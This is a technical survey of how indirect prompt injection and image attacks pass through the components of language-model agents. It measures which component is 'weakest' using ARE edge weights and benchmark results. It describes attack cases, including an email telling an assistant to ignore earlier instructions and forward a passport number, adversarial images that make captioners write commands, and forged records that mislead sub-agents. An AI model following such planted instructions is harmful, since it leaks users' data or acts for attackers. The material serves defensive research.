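# How hostile content moves through the components of a language-model agent, and which component is weakest

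## Background: the parts of an agent and how hostile content reaches them

A language-model agent is software in which a language model carries out a user's task by repeatedly reading observations and choosing actions, usually calls to tools such as a web browser or an email client. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user, and some of them write text or alter images to make the agent act for them instead. Most agents have several parts, and hostile content has to get through some of them before it causes a harmful action. Security researchers therefore ask which part is weakest. The answer depends on how the parts fit together and on what "weakest" means, since studies use the word for three different measurements.

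### The agent loop

The core of an agent is a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working environment, and sends the resulting prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer.

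He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper on defending agents, write the same loop in symbols. At step t the model receives the context

Hₜ = (T, A₁…Aₜ₋₁, O₁…Oₜ₋₁),

where T is the user's task, the A's are the past actions and the O's are the past observations, meaning whatever the tools returned. The model samples its next action Aₜ from a probability distribution that depends on Hₜ. The tools then return Oₜ, and the harness adds the new action and observation to form Hₜ₊₁. A web page that the agent fetched at step 2 is therefore still in front of the model at steps 3, 4 and 5, in the same sequence of text as the user's request.

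In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined how much this persistence helps an attacker. They ran an undefended agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, and grouped the runs by the round in which the hostile text first appeared. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches the goal. In four-round runs, the ASR was 60.53% when the text arrived in round one, 15.38% in round two, 5.88% in round three and zero in round four. In three-round runs, the ASRs for rounds one and two were much closer, at 40.26% and 35.00%.

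Wen and colleagues attribute the pattern to later model calls, each of which gives the planted instruction another chance to be followed. That is plausible, but runs in which the text appears early may also involve different tasks from runs in which it appears late. The zeros may also be partly an artefact of how the runs were sorted. If length was measured on the attacked run itself, a model that obeyed a last-round instruction by calling another tool would have made the run longer, and the instruction would no longer have been in the last round.

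### Parts that some agents add

The loop needs only a model, a harness and some tools. Many agents have more:

- A captioner turns images into text for the model that chooses the actions, which researchers call the policy model.
- A planner breaks the user's task into steps.
- An executor carries out the steps of a plan.
- An evaluator judges whether an attempt met the user's goal and, if it did not, may write feedback for another try.
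- A memory store keeps notes from one step or session for use in a later one.
- Sub-agents are further agents, usually with contexts of their own, to which a main agent hands part of the work.

Even a plain loop may include a step that rewrites the conversation. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version.

Adding components to an agent can make it more or less secure. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, point out that an attack must survive more processing before it leads to an action, but the defender also has more places to guard. The damage an attack causes depends heavily on the harness. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that a hostile rule inside a model may do nothing if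 the model has no authority to act, whereas an ordinary model that is only somewhat easy to mislead can cause serious harm if its harness gives it too many permissions.

### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content the agent will read rather than in the user's request. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect injection and showed that an outsider could attack other people's systems remotely by planting text where those systems were likely to retrieve it.

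He and colleagues describe a typical case. A user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's unread messages and draft a reply to each. One message is from an attacker, who needed only the user's email address to send it. It tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the user's passport number to an outside address. The assistant has to read the message to summarise it, so the text enters the context with the others. If the model treats that text as a command, its next tool call sends the passport number to that address.

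Two terms from older security work, source and sink, describe the ends of this path. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) defines a source as any tool whose return value may contain attacker-controlled content, and a sink as any tool whose use may have a security-relevant effect. Web search and reading email are sources. Sending email, running code and posting data to a web address are sinks. The paper also counts memory retrieval as a source, because an agent's own notes may repeat what a stranger wrote.

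He et al. distinguish attacks that call a tool the user's task never required, such as a money transfer during a summary, from attacks that change the arguments of a tool the task needs. A user who asks an agent to summarise some documents and publish the result has already authorised the publishing tool, so the attacker only has to influence what gets published. Removing tools the task doesn't need prevents the money transfer, but it doesn't prevent the attacker from changing the published text.

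Such attacks work outside the laboratory. Greshake et al. found that hidden text on a web page could steer the Bing chatbot in Microsoft's browser sidebar. He et al. cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract sensitive information by email without the victim clicking anything. Criminals have since adopted the method. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, another security company, found phishing emails aimed at both the human reader and the AI assistant. Neither finding establishes how often these attacks succeed against agents.

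### The usual attacker

Most studies assume roughly the same attacker, who controls some of the content the agent reads but cannot change the user's request, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the model's weights. They differ considerably in what the attacker can change. Wu and colleagues study a seller on a shopping site who can edit only their own listing, either by adding one piece of text or by changing one product image too slightly for people to notice. Wen and colleagues let the attacker influence anything that a tool returns.

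Attackers also differ in what they know. He et al. distinguish a "realistic" attacker, who knows neither the user's task nor the defence, from an adaptive attacker, who knows both, can watch the agent run and can refine the attack in response. They consider the adaptive attacker unlikely in practice and use it as a stress test. An attack success rate (ASR) therefore describes an agent facing a particular attacker, and rates from studies with different attackers are hard to compare.

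The usual attacker model leaves out some real dangers. Matsuoka lists several, including backdoors in a model's weights and malicious plugins. These can lead to the same tool call as an injected email, but investigators would need different evidence to find them, and operators would need different measures to remove them. Matsuoka and colleagues also exclude the case where the user hands over control outright. For example, if the user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, an attacker who can edit the file can add an item to the list.

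### Why one success rate does not locate a failure

Most evaluations report only the attack success rate (ASR) of the whole agent. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) uses a small example to show the limits of this number. Agent A fetches a poisoned web page and writes a summary of it to memory, which agent B reads and acts on. If the attack never succeeds, the ASR is 0%, but a designer can't tell from this number whether A left the hostile instruction out of its summary or A copied it and B refused to carry it out.

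The two cases need different fixes. If A dropped the instruction, A provided the protection, and we still don't know how B would respond to hostile text. Replacing A's model with a cheaper one could then expose B, even if B is unchanged. If B refused the instruction, it is still in memory, where a less resistant agent may read it later, so the designer should work on what A writes to memory.

A low attack success rate (ASR) can have causes other than the agent's resistance. The agent may never have encountered the hostile content, so Wu and colleagues start each test run on the page that contains it. The attack may also have been poorly designed. In one of Wang's scenarios, the planted text told the agent to raise its own privileges before acting, and the attack worked in only 2 of 132 runs. Wang attributes this to the clumsy design of the text rather than to real resistance in the models.

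An ASR above zero is just as hard to interpret, because different weaknesses can produce the same figure. If A copies the instruction into memory in 90% of runs and B obeys it in 20% of the runs where B reads it, the ASR is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. The ASR is also 18% if A copies the instruction in 20% of runs and B obeys it in 90% of the runs where B reads it.

The same invented numbers can be used to illustrate that "the weakest component" is ambiguous. In one version, A copies 90% of the time and B obeys 20% of the time.

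| Sense of "weakest" | What it measures | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | How much of the attacker influence entering a component leaves it again | 90% | 20% |
| Hardening gain | How far the whole agent's ASR falls if the component becomes robust | 18 points | 18 points |
| Damage if compromised | The whole agent's ASR when the attacker already controls the component's input or instructions (here, its instructions) | 20% | 100% |

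A is weaker than B when measured by pass-through. The two are equal in hardening gain, since perfecting either one brings the attack success rate to zero. B is much weaker when measured by damage if compromised, because an attacker who dictates B's instructions has already succeeded, while one who dictates A's must still get past B. A study that names a weakest component may be using any of these measures, and advice based on one measure can be wrong by another.

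Longer chains make the problem worse, and they are common. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) reviews 36 prominent studies and real incidents and finds at least 21 attacks that pass through four or more of seven stages, from first entry through persistence to the final harm. These stages describe an attacker's campaign and do not match the parts of an agent one for one. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses stages closer to how an agent operates. It divides an attack on an email agent into retrieval of the message, getting past the defence, the tool call, the arguments of that call and overall success, and finds that the stages differ substantially in difficulty.

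### What information-flow security supplied

Agent researchers have borrowed from three older lines of computer security work on following data through a system. One is the data-flow diagram, which engineers have long used to show a system as processes, data stores and outside parties, with arrows for the data that moves between them. Security teams mark where an arrow crosses from a less trusted zone into a more trusted one.

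Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) describes a formal model in which every piece of data has a security class, the classes are ordered, and information may flow only in the permitted direction. When a program combines two inputs, the result takes the lowest class at or above both of theirs, so a report that draws on a public file and a secret file is secret. For prompt injection, the relevant classes are trusted and untrusted. Anything a program computes from untrusted data is untrusted, and untrusted data should not determine what happens at a sink.

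Taint tracking applies this idea to running programs. A tracker marks data when it enters at a source, copies the mark through each operation and raises an alarm if marked data reaches a sink. Cai and colleagues give TaintDroid, a tracker for Android phones, as an example. Taint tracking works because a conventional program moves values between known locations by fixed operations, which the tracker can follow.

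A language model leaves no such trail, because it processes its whole context at once and any word of the output may depend on any word of the input. If an analyst applies Denning's rule strictly, everything the model produces after reading one stranger's email is untrusted, and an email assistant could never send a reply. If the analyst marks only text the model copies word for word, the tracker misses whatever the model summarises, translates or rephrases, which is most of what an agent passes on.

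Content can also steer an action without being copied into it. He and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to read a web page and then email Alice if the page is in English and Bob if it is not. The page's language determines who receives the email, though the email need not contain any of the page's text. Because the user asked for this, showing that untrusted content influenced a sink does not by itself prove an attack.

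These difficulties come from the way a model handles its prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the typed text as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

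Developers try to mark the difference. Codex's prompts, for instance, give messages roles that rank from system down to assistant. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) describes the intended order of authority as developer, operator, user, then environment, but finds that most agents treat input from the environment as highly trustworthy. A role indicates how much weight the model should give a message, but nothing in the model enforces it.

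David C concludes that developers may never fully cure prompt injection and should limit what a misled model can do. This means that nobody can determine how influence flows through an agent just by reading its code. Researchers have to estimate it by running the agent under attack, so the arrows in an agent graph are labelled with measured rates instead of the fixed labels of a classical analysis.

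## The agent graph and the influence carried by each edge

Wu and colleagues developed Agent Robustness Evaluation (ARE), in which an analyst draws an agent as a graph, runs it under attack and measures the attacker influence each connection carries as a weight between 0 and 1. These weights show where an attack loses strength, which the attack success rate (ASR) of the whole agent cannot show. The weights are easy to over-interpret, and some of the uses Wu and colleagues propose for them work only if the attacker never changes tactics.

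### Drawing the agent

ARE represents an agent as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes and E the set of edges. The node v_env stands for everything the agent observes in its environment. The node v_finish marks the end of the run and has no outgoing edges. Every other node is a component, and an edge runs from a component to any component that uses its output.

The simplest agent in the paper has only a policy model, and a second version adds a captioner. The reflexion agent adds an evaluator, whose written feedback on a rejected attempt is called a reflection. In the tree search agent, the policy model proposes several actions at each step, a value function scores them, and a search algorithm picks one.

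### The weight of an edge

Suppose an edge e carries a particular value c, such as one caption. Wu and colleagues define the adversarial influence of that value, AdvIn(c), as the tightest upper bound on the expected ASR when e carries c and the attacker interferes with nothing further downstream. The weight of the edge is the average:

λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)], with c drawn from pₑ,

where pₑ is the distribution of values that cross e once everything upstream has run, under attack or not.

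The phrase "upper bound" needs some care. A downstream component that did the attacker's bidding whatever it read would give every value a score of 1, and the weights would be useless. Wu and colleagues avoid this by imagining a downstream component that faithfully follows what it receives. They also assume a deterministic environment, so each value scores either 0 or 1:

| Value on the edge | AdvIn(c) = 1 if |
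|---|---|
| Observation | it comes from the untrusted part of the environment |
| Caption | a policy model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal |
| Action | it leads to the attacker's goal |
| Reflection | a policy model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal |
| Nothing (the edge did not run) | never; the score is 0 |

In their worked example, a captioner feeds a policy model. In 80% of runs the caption directs the policy model toward the attacker's goal, and the policy model follows those captions half the time. The edge from captioner to policy model still has weight 0.8, because a policy model that always followed the caption would reach the attacker's goal in 80% of runs. The edge leaving the policy model carries actions, and only 40% of those lead to the attacker's goal, so its weight is 0.4, which means the policy model halved the influence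 that reached it.

Untrusted observations score 1 no matter how clumsy the attack is, so the edge into the first attacked component starts at 1 by definition. A badly written attack therefore makes that component look robust.

The rule for edges that do not run matters in agents that branch. If an evaluator accepts the first attempt in 40% of runs, the policy model makes a second attempt in only 60%, so the edge from the environment into that attempt cannot weigh more than 0.6. This makes sense for measuring risk to the whole agent, but it can hide a component that is easily influenced but seldom used. If an evaluator writes a reflection in 20% of runs and half of those reflections are hostile, the edge weighs only 0.1. If the developer later makes the evaluator stricter, so that it writes reflections in most runs, the weight could rise several-fold with no change in the attack.

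### Influence along a single chain

Consider components in a row, each reading only the output of the one before, with hostile content entering at the start and nowhere else. The definition implies that λ cannot rise along such a chain. Let e be the edge into component B and e′ the edge out of it. Whatever downstream system we imagine after e′, the combination of B and that system is itself a possible downstream system for e. The upper bound at e therefore already covers it. Averaging over the values on e gives

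λ(e′) ≤ λ(e).

With the scoring in the table, the inequality also requires that B never turn a harmless input into a harmful output. It would fail if, for example, a policy model misread a harmless caption and happened to do what the attacker wanted. Such errors should be rare when the attacker's goal is specific, and they would show up in runs without an attack.

The attack success rate (ASR) of the whole agent is the weight of the last edge. It can't exceed the smallest weight anywhere on the chain, because an attack fails if any component stops it. If four components pass on 90%, 90%, 5% and 90% of the hostile content that reaches them, the ASR is at most 5%. The most robust component therefore sets the limit.

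In some models, longer chains of agents are more likely to fail. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) models d agents in sequence, each of which returns a wrong result with probability V under attack, and treats the system as failed if any of them does. If the errors are independent, the probability of failure is 1 − (1 − V)ᵈ, which is 41% for V = 10% and five agents. Adding agents makes failure more likely in this model because any agent can introduce an error that ruins the result. It makes failure less likely in the ARE chain of the previous paragraph, where the attacker has a single way in and must get past every agent.

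### Alternative routes and new attacked inputs

When hostile text can reach a harmful action by any of several routes, the combined ASR is at least as high as that of the most vulnerable route, which can fairly be called the weakest link. Suppose attacks succeed through a web reader in 20% of runs and through an email reader in 60%. The combined ASR is then between 60% and 80%, depending on how often both routes succeed in the same run. If they succeed independently, it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.4, or 68%. Blocking every attack through the web reader would still leave an ASR of 60%, while doing the same for the email reader would leave 20%.

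Adding a component can give hostile content a new route through the agent. According to Wu and colleagues, a component that reads only trusted input will usually lower λ by blocking some of the hostile content. If the attacker can also reach the component's input, the graph gains another edge of weight 1, and the agent may become less robust than before. They observed both outcomes when they added an evaluator to a web agent.

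Some attacks depend on a combination of edges. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests a two-part attack under four conditions: neither part present, each part alone, and both together. If each part were harmless alone, an analyst who scored the edges separately would give both edges a weight of 0, even though the component that received both parts could produce a harmful action every time. The analyst would have to score combinations of edges, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of edges.

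### When pass rates can be multiplied

An edge weight λ depends on everything upstream, so testing each component separately and multiplying the results along a route may not capture it. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) separates component metrics, which describe one part and ignore its interactions, from cumulative metrics, which combine the parts through a model of how they connect. In these terms, λ is a cumulative metric, and the share of hostile inputs that one component lets through on a test bench is a component metric.

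Multiplying rates along a chain is exact if each rate is measured on the inputs that reach that point. In the captioner example, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 is correct because the 0.5 describes how the policy model responds to this captioner's hostile captions. Multiplication stops being exact when the rates come from separate tests. For example, suppose an attacker sends half blunt and half subtle messages through two filters in a row, and both filters stop every blunt message and miss every subtle one. Each filter passes 50% of the messages when tested alone, so the product is 25%, but 50% get through both because only subtle messages reach the second filter.

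Multiplying the components' separate error rates can misestimate the combined rate by far more than a factor of two. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records among genuine files and asked agents questions about 180 fictional facts. Each forgery had two visible flaws: it was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the reference line that every genuine record carried. One setting used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, with the strong model Opus 5 as orchestrator and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 as a sub-agent that searched the files. The heaviest forgery was a set of five documents. Against it, Opus adopted the false answer on 1 of the 180 facts when it read the files itself, and Haiku alone adopted it on 136. Multiplying these rates predicts an error rate of about 0.4% for the pair, but the measured rate was 75 in 180, or 42%.

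The product is wrong by a factor of about a hundred because Opus read the forged files itself in one case and Haiku's report in the other. When Opus read the files, it detected the missing reference line every time. When Haiku searched, its report mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 runs. Opus then gave the false answer in 21 of those 96 runs, and in 54 of the 84 where the report left the problem out. Wang and Mannby point out that this is a correlation, since what Haiku reported was not randomised, and a milder forgery did not show the same pattern. Still, the orchestrator's 1-in-180 rate did not hold for second-hand evidence.

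In a simulated chain from the same paper, an attacker misled a worker model, which reported to an aggregator that never saw the original source. The five aggregators tested repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. When they also received the source, they made no errors in 780 trials, although the workers were still wrong. Adding one edge that carried clean evidence cut the aggregators' pass rate from 99% to zero. Because a component's pass rate depends on its position in the graph, it has to be measured again when the component is moved to another agent.

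Treating attack paths as independent when they share a step can overstate the attacker's chance of success. *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an attacker who must complete one exploit and can then use any of five others to reach the target, with each exploit having a 50% chance of success. The correct probability of reaching the target is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 0.48. Treating the five paths as independent gives 1 − 0.75⁵, or 0.76, because it allows the attacker five separate chances at the first exploit. Agents have the same structure whenever one summary or caption feeds several later components.

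Information theory has a version of this calculation that holds under weaker assumptions. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, study networks of noisy components in which each output depends only on that component's inputs and fresh randomness. They give each component a coefficient η, which in one version is the largest change in its output distribution that a change of input can produce. It ranges from 0 for a component that ignores its input to 1 for one that gives completely different outputs for some pair of inputs. The source's influence on the final output is at most the probability that a path between them survives when each component is deleted independently with probability 1 − η. This bound is η² for two components in series and 2η − η² for two in parallel, or 25% and 75% when η = 0.5.

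The theorem allows multiplication because η is a worst case over all inputs, so it does not matter which inputs the earlier components let through. The filters above would each have η = 1, since each treats a subtle hostile message quite differently from some other message, and the resulting bound of 100% is true but uninformative. Language models have the same problem. For example, a useful captioner writes different captions for different images, which puts its η close to 1. An analyst could get a smaller η by considering only the inputs an attacker can create and the outputs that matter to the attacker, but would then have to search all those inputs for the worst one. Wu and colleagues instead measure particular attacks, which is feasible but gives no guarantee.

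### Three senses of "weakest"

Edge weights allow a more exact definition of pass-through, the first of the three meanings of "weakest" from the background section. Pass-through is the weight leaving a component divided by the weight entering it. If a component has several attacked inputs, the analyst has to specify how their weights combine. Hardening gain is still a fall in the whole agent's ASR, and damage if compromised is still a level of that ASR.

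In a hypothetical agent, each of the three measures can identify a different component as the weakest. A reader summarises web pages for an operator, which has all the tools. The reader copies hostile instructions into 90% of its summaries, but the operator follows the instructions in only 5% of the hostile summaries it receives. A separate mail handler reads incoming email and follows the instructions in 40% of hostile messages. It has fewer tools than the operator, so following those instructions achieves the attacker's goal only half the time.

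The web route succeeds in 4.5% of runs (0.9 × 0.05) and the mail route in 20% (0.4 × 0.5). If the attacker tries both routes and they succeed independently, the ASR is 23.6%. For the last column, suppose the attacker writes one component's instructions and attacks nothing else.

| Component | Pass-through | Hardening gain | Damage if compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | **90%** | 3.6 points | 5% |
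| Mail handler | 40% | **19.1 points** | 50% |
| Operator | 5% | 3.6 points | **100%** |

The mail handler's pass-through counts the messages it obeys, without accounting for the limits of its tools. The reader has the worst pass-through, but replacing it would barely help because the operator already stops nearly everything the reader lets through. Against this attacker, the mail handler is the component to fix. The operator is the most resistant of the three, but it would do the most harm if the attacker controlled it, which is a reason to guard its instructions closely.

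Edge weights give pass-through almost directly, but the other two require further runs or assumptions. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers strengthen the "most vulnerable edges" first, but the edges with the highest weights are usually those nearest the environment, where λ starts at 1. A high weight there may only mean that the attack has not yet passed through any component that could stop it.

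Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent, meaning the least capable model that handles the evidence. Their best evidence is an experiment in which replacing the Haiku sub-agent with a second copy of Opus cut errors under the heaviest forgery from 75 in 180 to zero. However, changing the orchestrator's side worked about as well. In a smaller test with 15 errors in 40 runs, telling the orchestrator to read the record itself cut errors to zero, and a check given only a warning that the files might be unreliable cut them to one. Two components in series should behave like this, since stopping the error at either one is enough. The sub-agent was the leakier component, but the gains from hardening it don't show that.

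The paper's claim that the system's error rate is close to the weak reader's holds better for some forgeries than others. Under a milder forgery, a false note signed by a senior archivist, the weak reader, Haiku, failed on 22 facts by itself and the combined system failed on 20. Under the heaviest forgery, the figures were 136 and 75. Even in the milder case, both failed on only five of the same facts, compared with the 2.4 expected by chance. Some of the mismatch is noise, since two measurements of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time across the study. Still, the small overlap means that similar totals are weak evidence that the system simply inherits the reader's mistakes.

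*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) uses "weak link" in another sense, for the points where a multi-agent system fails to refuse a user's harmful request. In a system built on the Magentic framework, the orchestrator recognised the malicious intent, but a sub-agent that had received only its own small step carried it out. In a system built on LangGraph, a sub-agent refused, but the orchestrator passed the job to another, which complied. The harmful task succeeded both times, so the two cases count the same towards the attack success rate (ASR). In the Magentic case, it's hard to blame either node, because the edge carried too little information for the sub-agent to see the purpose of its step.

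### Reusing weights when the attacker adapts

Wu and colleagues present reuse as a practical advantage of ARE. They argue that an analyst can measure λ(e) once and keep it while trying different downstream components, because AdvIn does not depend on the real downstream components and pₑ depends only on what is upstream. But pₑ also depends on the attack, which their argument omits. An attacker who learns of a new downstream component may write different text, which changes the values crossing e even if the upstream design stays the same.

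Suppose the attack in the 0.8 and 0.4 example used blunt commands, and the developer adds a filter that removes every blunt caption. With the old weights, the predicted ASR is zero. The attacker then switches to a subtler message that produces a hostile caption in only 50% of runs but always gets past the filter. If the policy model still follows half of these captions, the ASR is 25%. Before the filter was added, the subtler message would have been a worse choice than blunt commands, so the original measurement missed it.

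We can repair the reuse argument by defining a separate weight λₐ(e) for edge e under each attack a. If every route to the harmful action passes through e, the ASR under a is at most λₐ(e), whatever happens after e. To bound the ASR under all attacks, the analyst needs the largest λₐ(e) that any attack can achieve. This maximum is reusable because it already allows for an attacker who adapts, but finding it is much harder than running one attack.

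Wu and colleagues sometimes conflate these two numbers. One of their defences has a language model caption each image separately and override any text that disagrees. In an earlier experiment, their image attack had made 38% of such a model's captions hostile. They conclude from that figure that the defended agent's ASR is at most 38% "against a determined adversary". Yet they acknowledge in discussing the study's limitations that their attacks give only a lower bound on the risk. A determined adversary might find a more effective image. The 38% figure limits only what their own attack can achieve, so developers should not treat it as a safety margin.

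### Loops

Reuse also assumes a fixed upstream and downstream, which an agent loop doesn't have. An action changes what the agent observes next, so the policy model is upstream of itself. The chain inequality and Polyanskiy and Wu's bounds both apply only to graphs without cycles.

The usual solution is to unroll the loop, drawing a new copy of each component every time it runs. Wu and colleagues do this for the reflexion agent, giving it one policy node for each of its two attempts. *PropGuard* (2026), a defence for groups of communicating agents, does it more systematically. It labels each agent's state and messages with the round in which they occur, so agent i in round t is distinct from agent i in round t + 1, and influence only moves forward in time.

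Attack graphs for office networks also contain cycles, but Homer and colleagues could treat them more simply because an attacker who returns to a machine they already control gains nothing. Their method only has to prevent a cycle from raising its own probability. In an agent, another pass through the loop can matter because the model reads the hostile text again.

How much the extra passes add to an attacker's chance of success depends on how correlated their outcomes are. If hostile text has a 10% chance of success at each of ten independent steps, the chance of at least one success is 65%, but it stays at 10% if the model makes the same choice every time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with deliberately injected faults in which blind retries repeated the same errors, which suggests that the steps are not independent. Those experiments tested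 general faults rather than attacks, and in the AgentDojo runs described in the background section, hostile text did better when it arrived earlier, which suggests that extra passes do help an attacker somewhat. Analysts can't safely assume either extreme, so they have to measure the unrolled run as a whole.

### Agents that collapse to one node

The graph is most informative when an agent has several components that pass each other limited outputs. Many current agents lack this structure. A coding agent such as Codex is mostly one model with one growing context. Its ARE graph has an edge of weight 1 from the environment to the model and an edge from the model to the finish whose weight is the ASR, so the graph adds no information beyond the ASR itself.

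Systems with several named agents can collapse in the same way. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) reports 252 runs of prompt injection against planners for robot teams, with up to three robots sharing a single planning context. The robots carried out the attacker's goal at almost the same rate as the planner attempted it, so almost nothing stopped attacks between plan and action. In 43.3% of the multi-agent injection runs, the planner gave the hostile job to a robot the attacker had not targeted, while the targeted robot continued its normal work. The important node in the graph is therefore the shared context, since a graph with one node per robot would show the harm coming from a robot that was never targeted.

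One remedy is to make each step a node. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breaking Agent Backbones* that the model keeps no memory between calls, so everything that can affect its output at a given step is in the context it receives. They use this to isolate "threat snapshots", single model calls with an attack inserted into the context, and represent a longer attack as a chain of snapshots, one for each step the attacker needs.

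This recovers some structure, but the graph is dense. Because the context accumulates, each tool result is a direct input to every later model call. A run with ten model calls has 45 edges from earlier tool results to later calls, not counting those from the model's own past actions. The single-chain inequality rarely applies here because there is almost always another route.

A more detailed graph has a separate node for each segment of the context, such as the user's request, each email and each web page. *ARGUS* (2026), a defence that checks where an action's justification comes from, takes this approach and describes an injection as successful when untrusted context becomes "causal support" for a harmful action. The edges from segments to actions are not visible in the software and have to be estimated, for instance by rerunning a step without one email and seeing whether the action changes.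 This test fails when two emails carry the same hostile instruction and either is enough to cause the action. Removing one changes nothing, so both emails get a weight of zero even though the attack succeeded.

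## Inputs: text, images and captioners

Hostile content usually enters an agent as text or as an image. Wu and colleagues measured how far each kind gets in VWA-Adv, the benchmark they used to test their agent graph. They ran most of their edge-by-edge tests on GPT-4o, a 2024 model now several generations behind, so their percentages are historical. Later tests support some of the explanations for those percentages better than others.

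### The VWA-Adv benchmark

VWA-Adv consists of 200 attack tasks in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classifieds site, a Reddit forum and an online shop. To build each one, Wu and colleagues took an ordinary user task and ran the best available agent on it. If the agent failed, they picked another task, because they wanted tasks that agents could solve without an attack. They then chose a piece of text or an image that the agent had seen during the task and put it under the attacker's control.

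Each task gives the attacker one goal. Some goals are to make the agent report false information, such as the wrong colour, price or seller's email address. Others are to make it take an action, such as adding an item to the cart or posting a comment. At the end of the run, a script checks whether the attacker succeeded, for example by looking in the cart or comparing the agent's answer with the false one. The user's task and the attacker's goal have different success criteria, so an agent cannot meet the attacker's goal just by completing the user's task.

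The attacker controls one piece of text or one image in their own listing. An image attack may change each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 256, and the image fills less than 5% of the screenshot.

Every run starts on the page with the hostile content, so the attack success rate (ASR) covers only agents that have already reached it. If only one agent in ten opened the listing, an ASR of 40% would mean that the attack succeeded in 4% of all runs. Choosing solvable tasks may also raise the ASR, because an agent that gets lost on a harder task may fail at both the user's task and the attacker's.

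### Four routes into GPT-4o

The last column below shows the final attack success rate (ASR) divided by λ, the weight of the edge entering the policy model. This weight is the share of captions that are hostile, or 1 when the model reads the attacker's text or image directly.

| What the attacker alters | Hostile captions | Final ASR | ASR ÷ weight entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the listing | – | 40% | 40% |
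| Image, described by an open-weight captioner | 92% | 31% | 34% |
| Image, described by GPT-4o itself | 38% | 19% | 50% |
| Image, seen only in the screenshot | – | 10% | 10% |

All the user tasks required looking at the screenshot, so GPT-4o often had visual evidence that could have exposed a false claim. It still followed the injected text in 40% of runs. Wu and colleagues chose the wording for its effect on an older model, GPT-4V, so text written specifically for GPT-4o might have succeeded more often.

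The image attacks work because vision models respond to patterns of pixels that people overlook. In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the captioner and can calculate how small changes to a picture affect the probability that the captioner will write a particular sentence, then make the changes that raise that probability. The picture still looks normal to a shopper, but instead of describing it, the captioner may write a paragraph of instructions, such as an order to upvote a post before doing anything else.

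OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's weights, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for that model. Wu and colleagues instead used several public models that score how well an image matches a text, and altered pictures until these models matched them to a false description. The attack works only if GPT-4o makes the same mistake. This is called a transfer attack, and it usually works less well than a white-box attack.

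### What the captioner added

Developers added captioners to web agents because captions helped the agents complete ordinary tasks. The captioner also let an attacker who could only alter images insert text into the policy model's input. Image attacks succeeded 10% of the time without captions and 31% of the time with the open-weight captioner, compared with 40% for injected text.

However, those agents differ in two ways, because one has captions and its attacker also knows the captioner's weights. The self-captioning agent helps separate the two effects, since it has captions but its attacker can't inspect the model that writes them. Its ASR of 19% suggests that captions alone account for about 9 of the 21 extra points, and access to the weights for the other 12. This split is approximate because GPT-4o is also a much more capable captioner than the open-weight model.

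A captioner may help an attacker even when its weights are secret, because it processes each image separately, whereas in a screenshot the same image is a small part of a crowded page.

### The policy model's pass-through is not constant

Hostile captions of one kind succeeded against the same model 34% of the time (0.31 ÷ 0.92), and those of the other kind succeeded 50% of the time (0.19 ÷ 0.38). If both tests covered all 200 tasks, about 62 of 184 hostile captions succeeded in the first test and 38 of 76 in the second, a larger gap than chance would usually produce.

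One possible reason is that the captions differed. Wu and colleagues made the open-weight captioner write many captions that were blatant commands, in capitals and with several exclamation marks. The transfer attack aimed to produce short false descriptions, such as "a white cellphone", which contain little that a policy model could recognize as an attack.

The ratio also assumes that every success came through a hostile caption. That assumption is reasonable for the open-weight captioner, since the attacker tuned the image to that captioner and not to GPT-4o. But it's doubtful for the self-captioning agent, because GPT-4o saw the altered image twice, first on its own and then in the screenshot.

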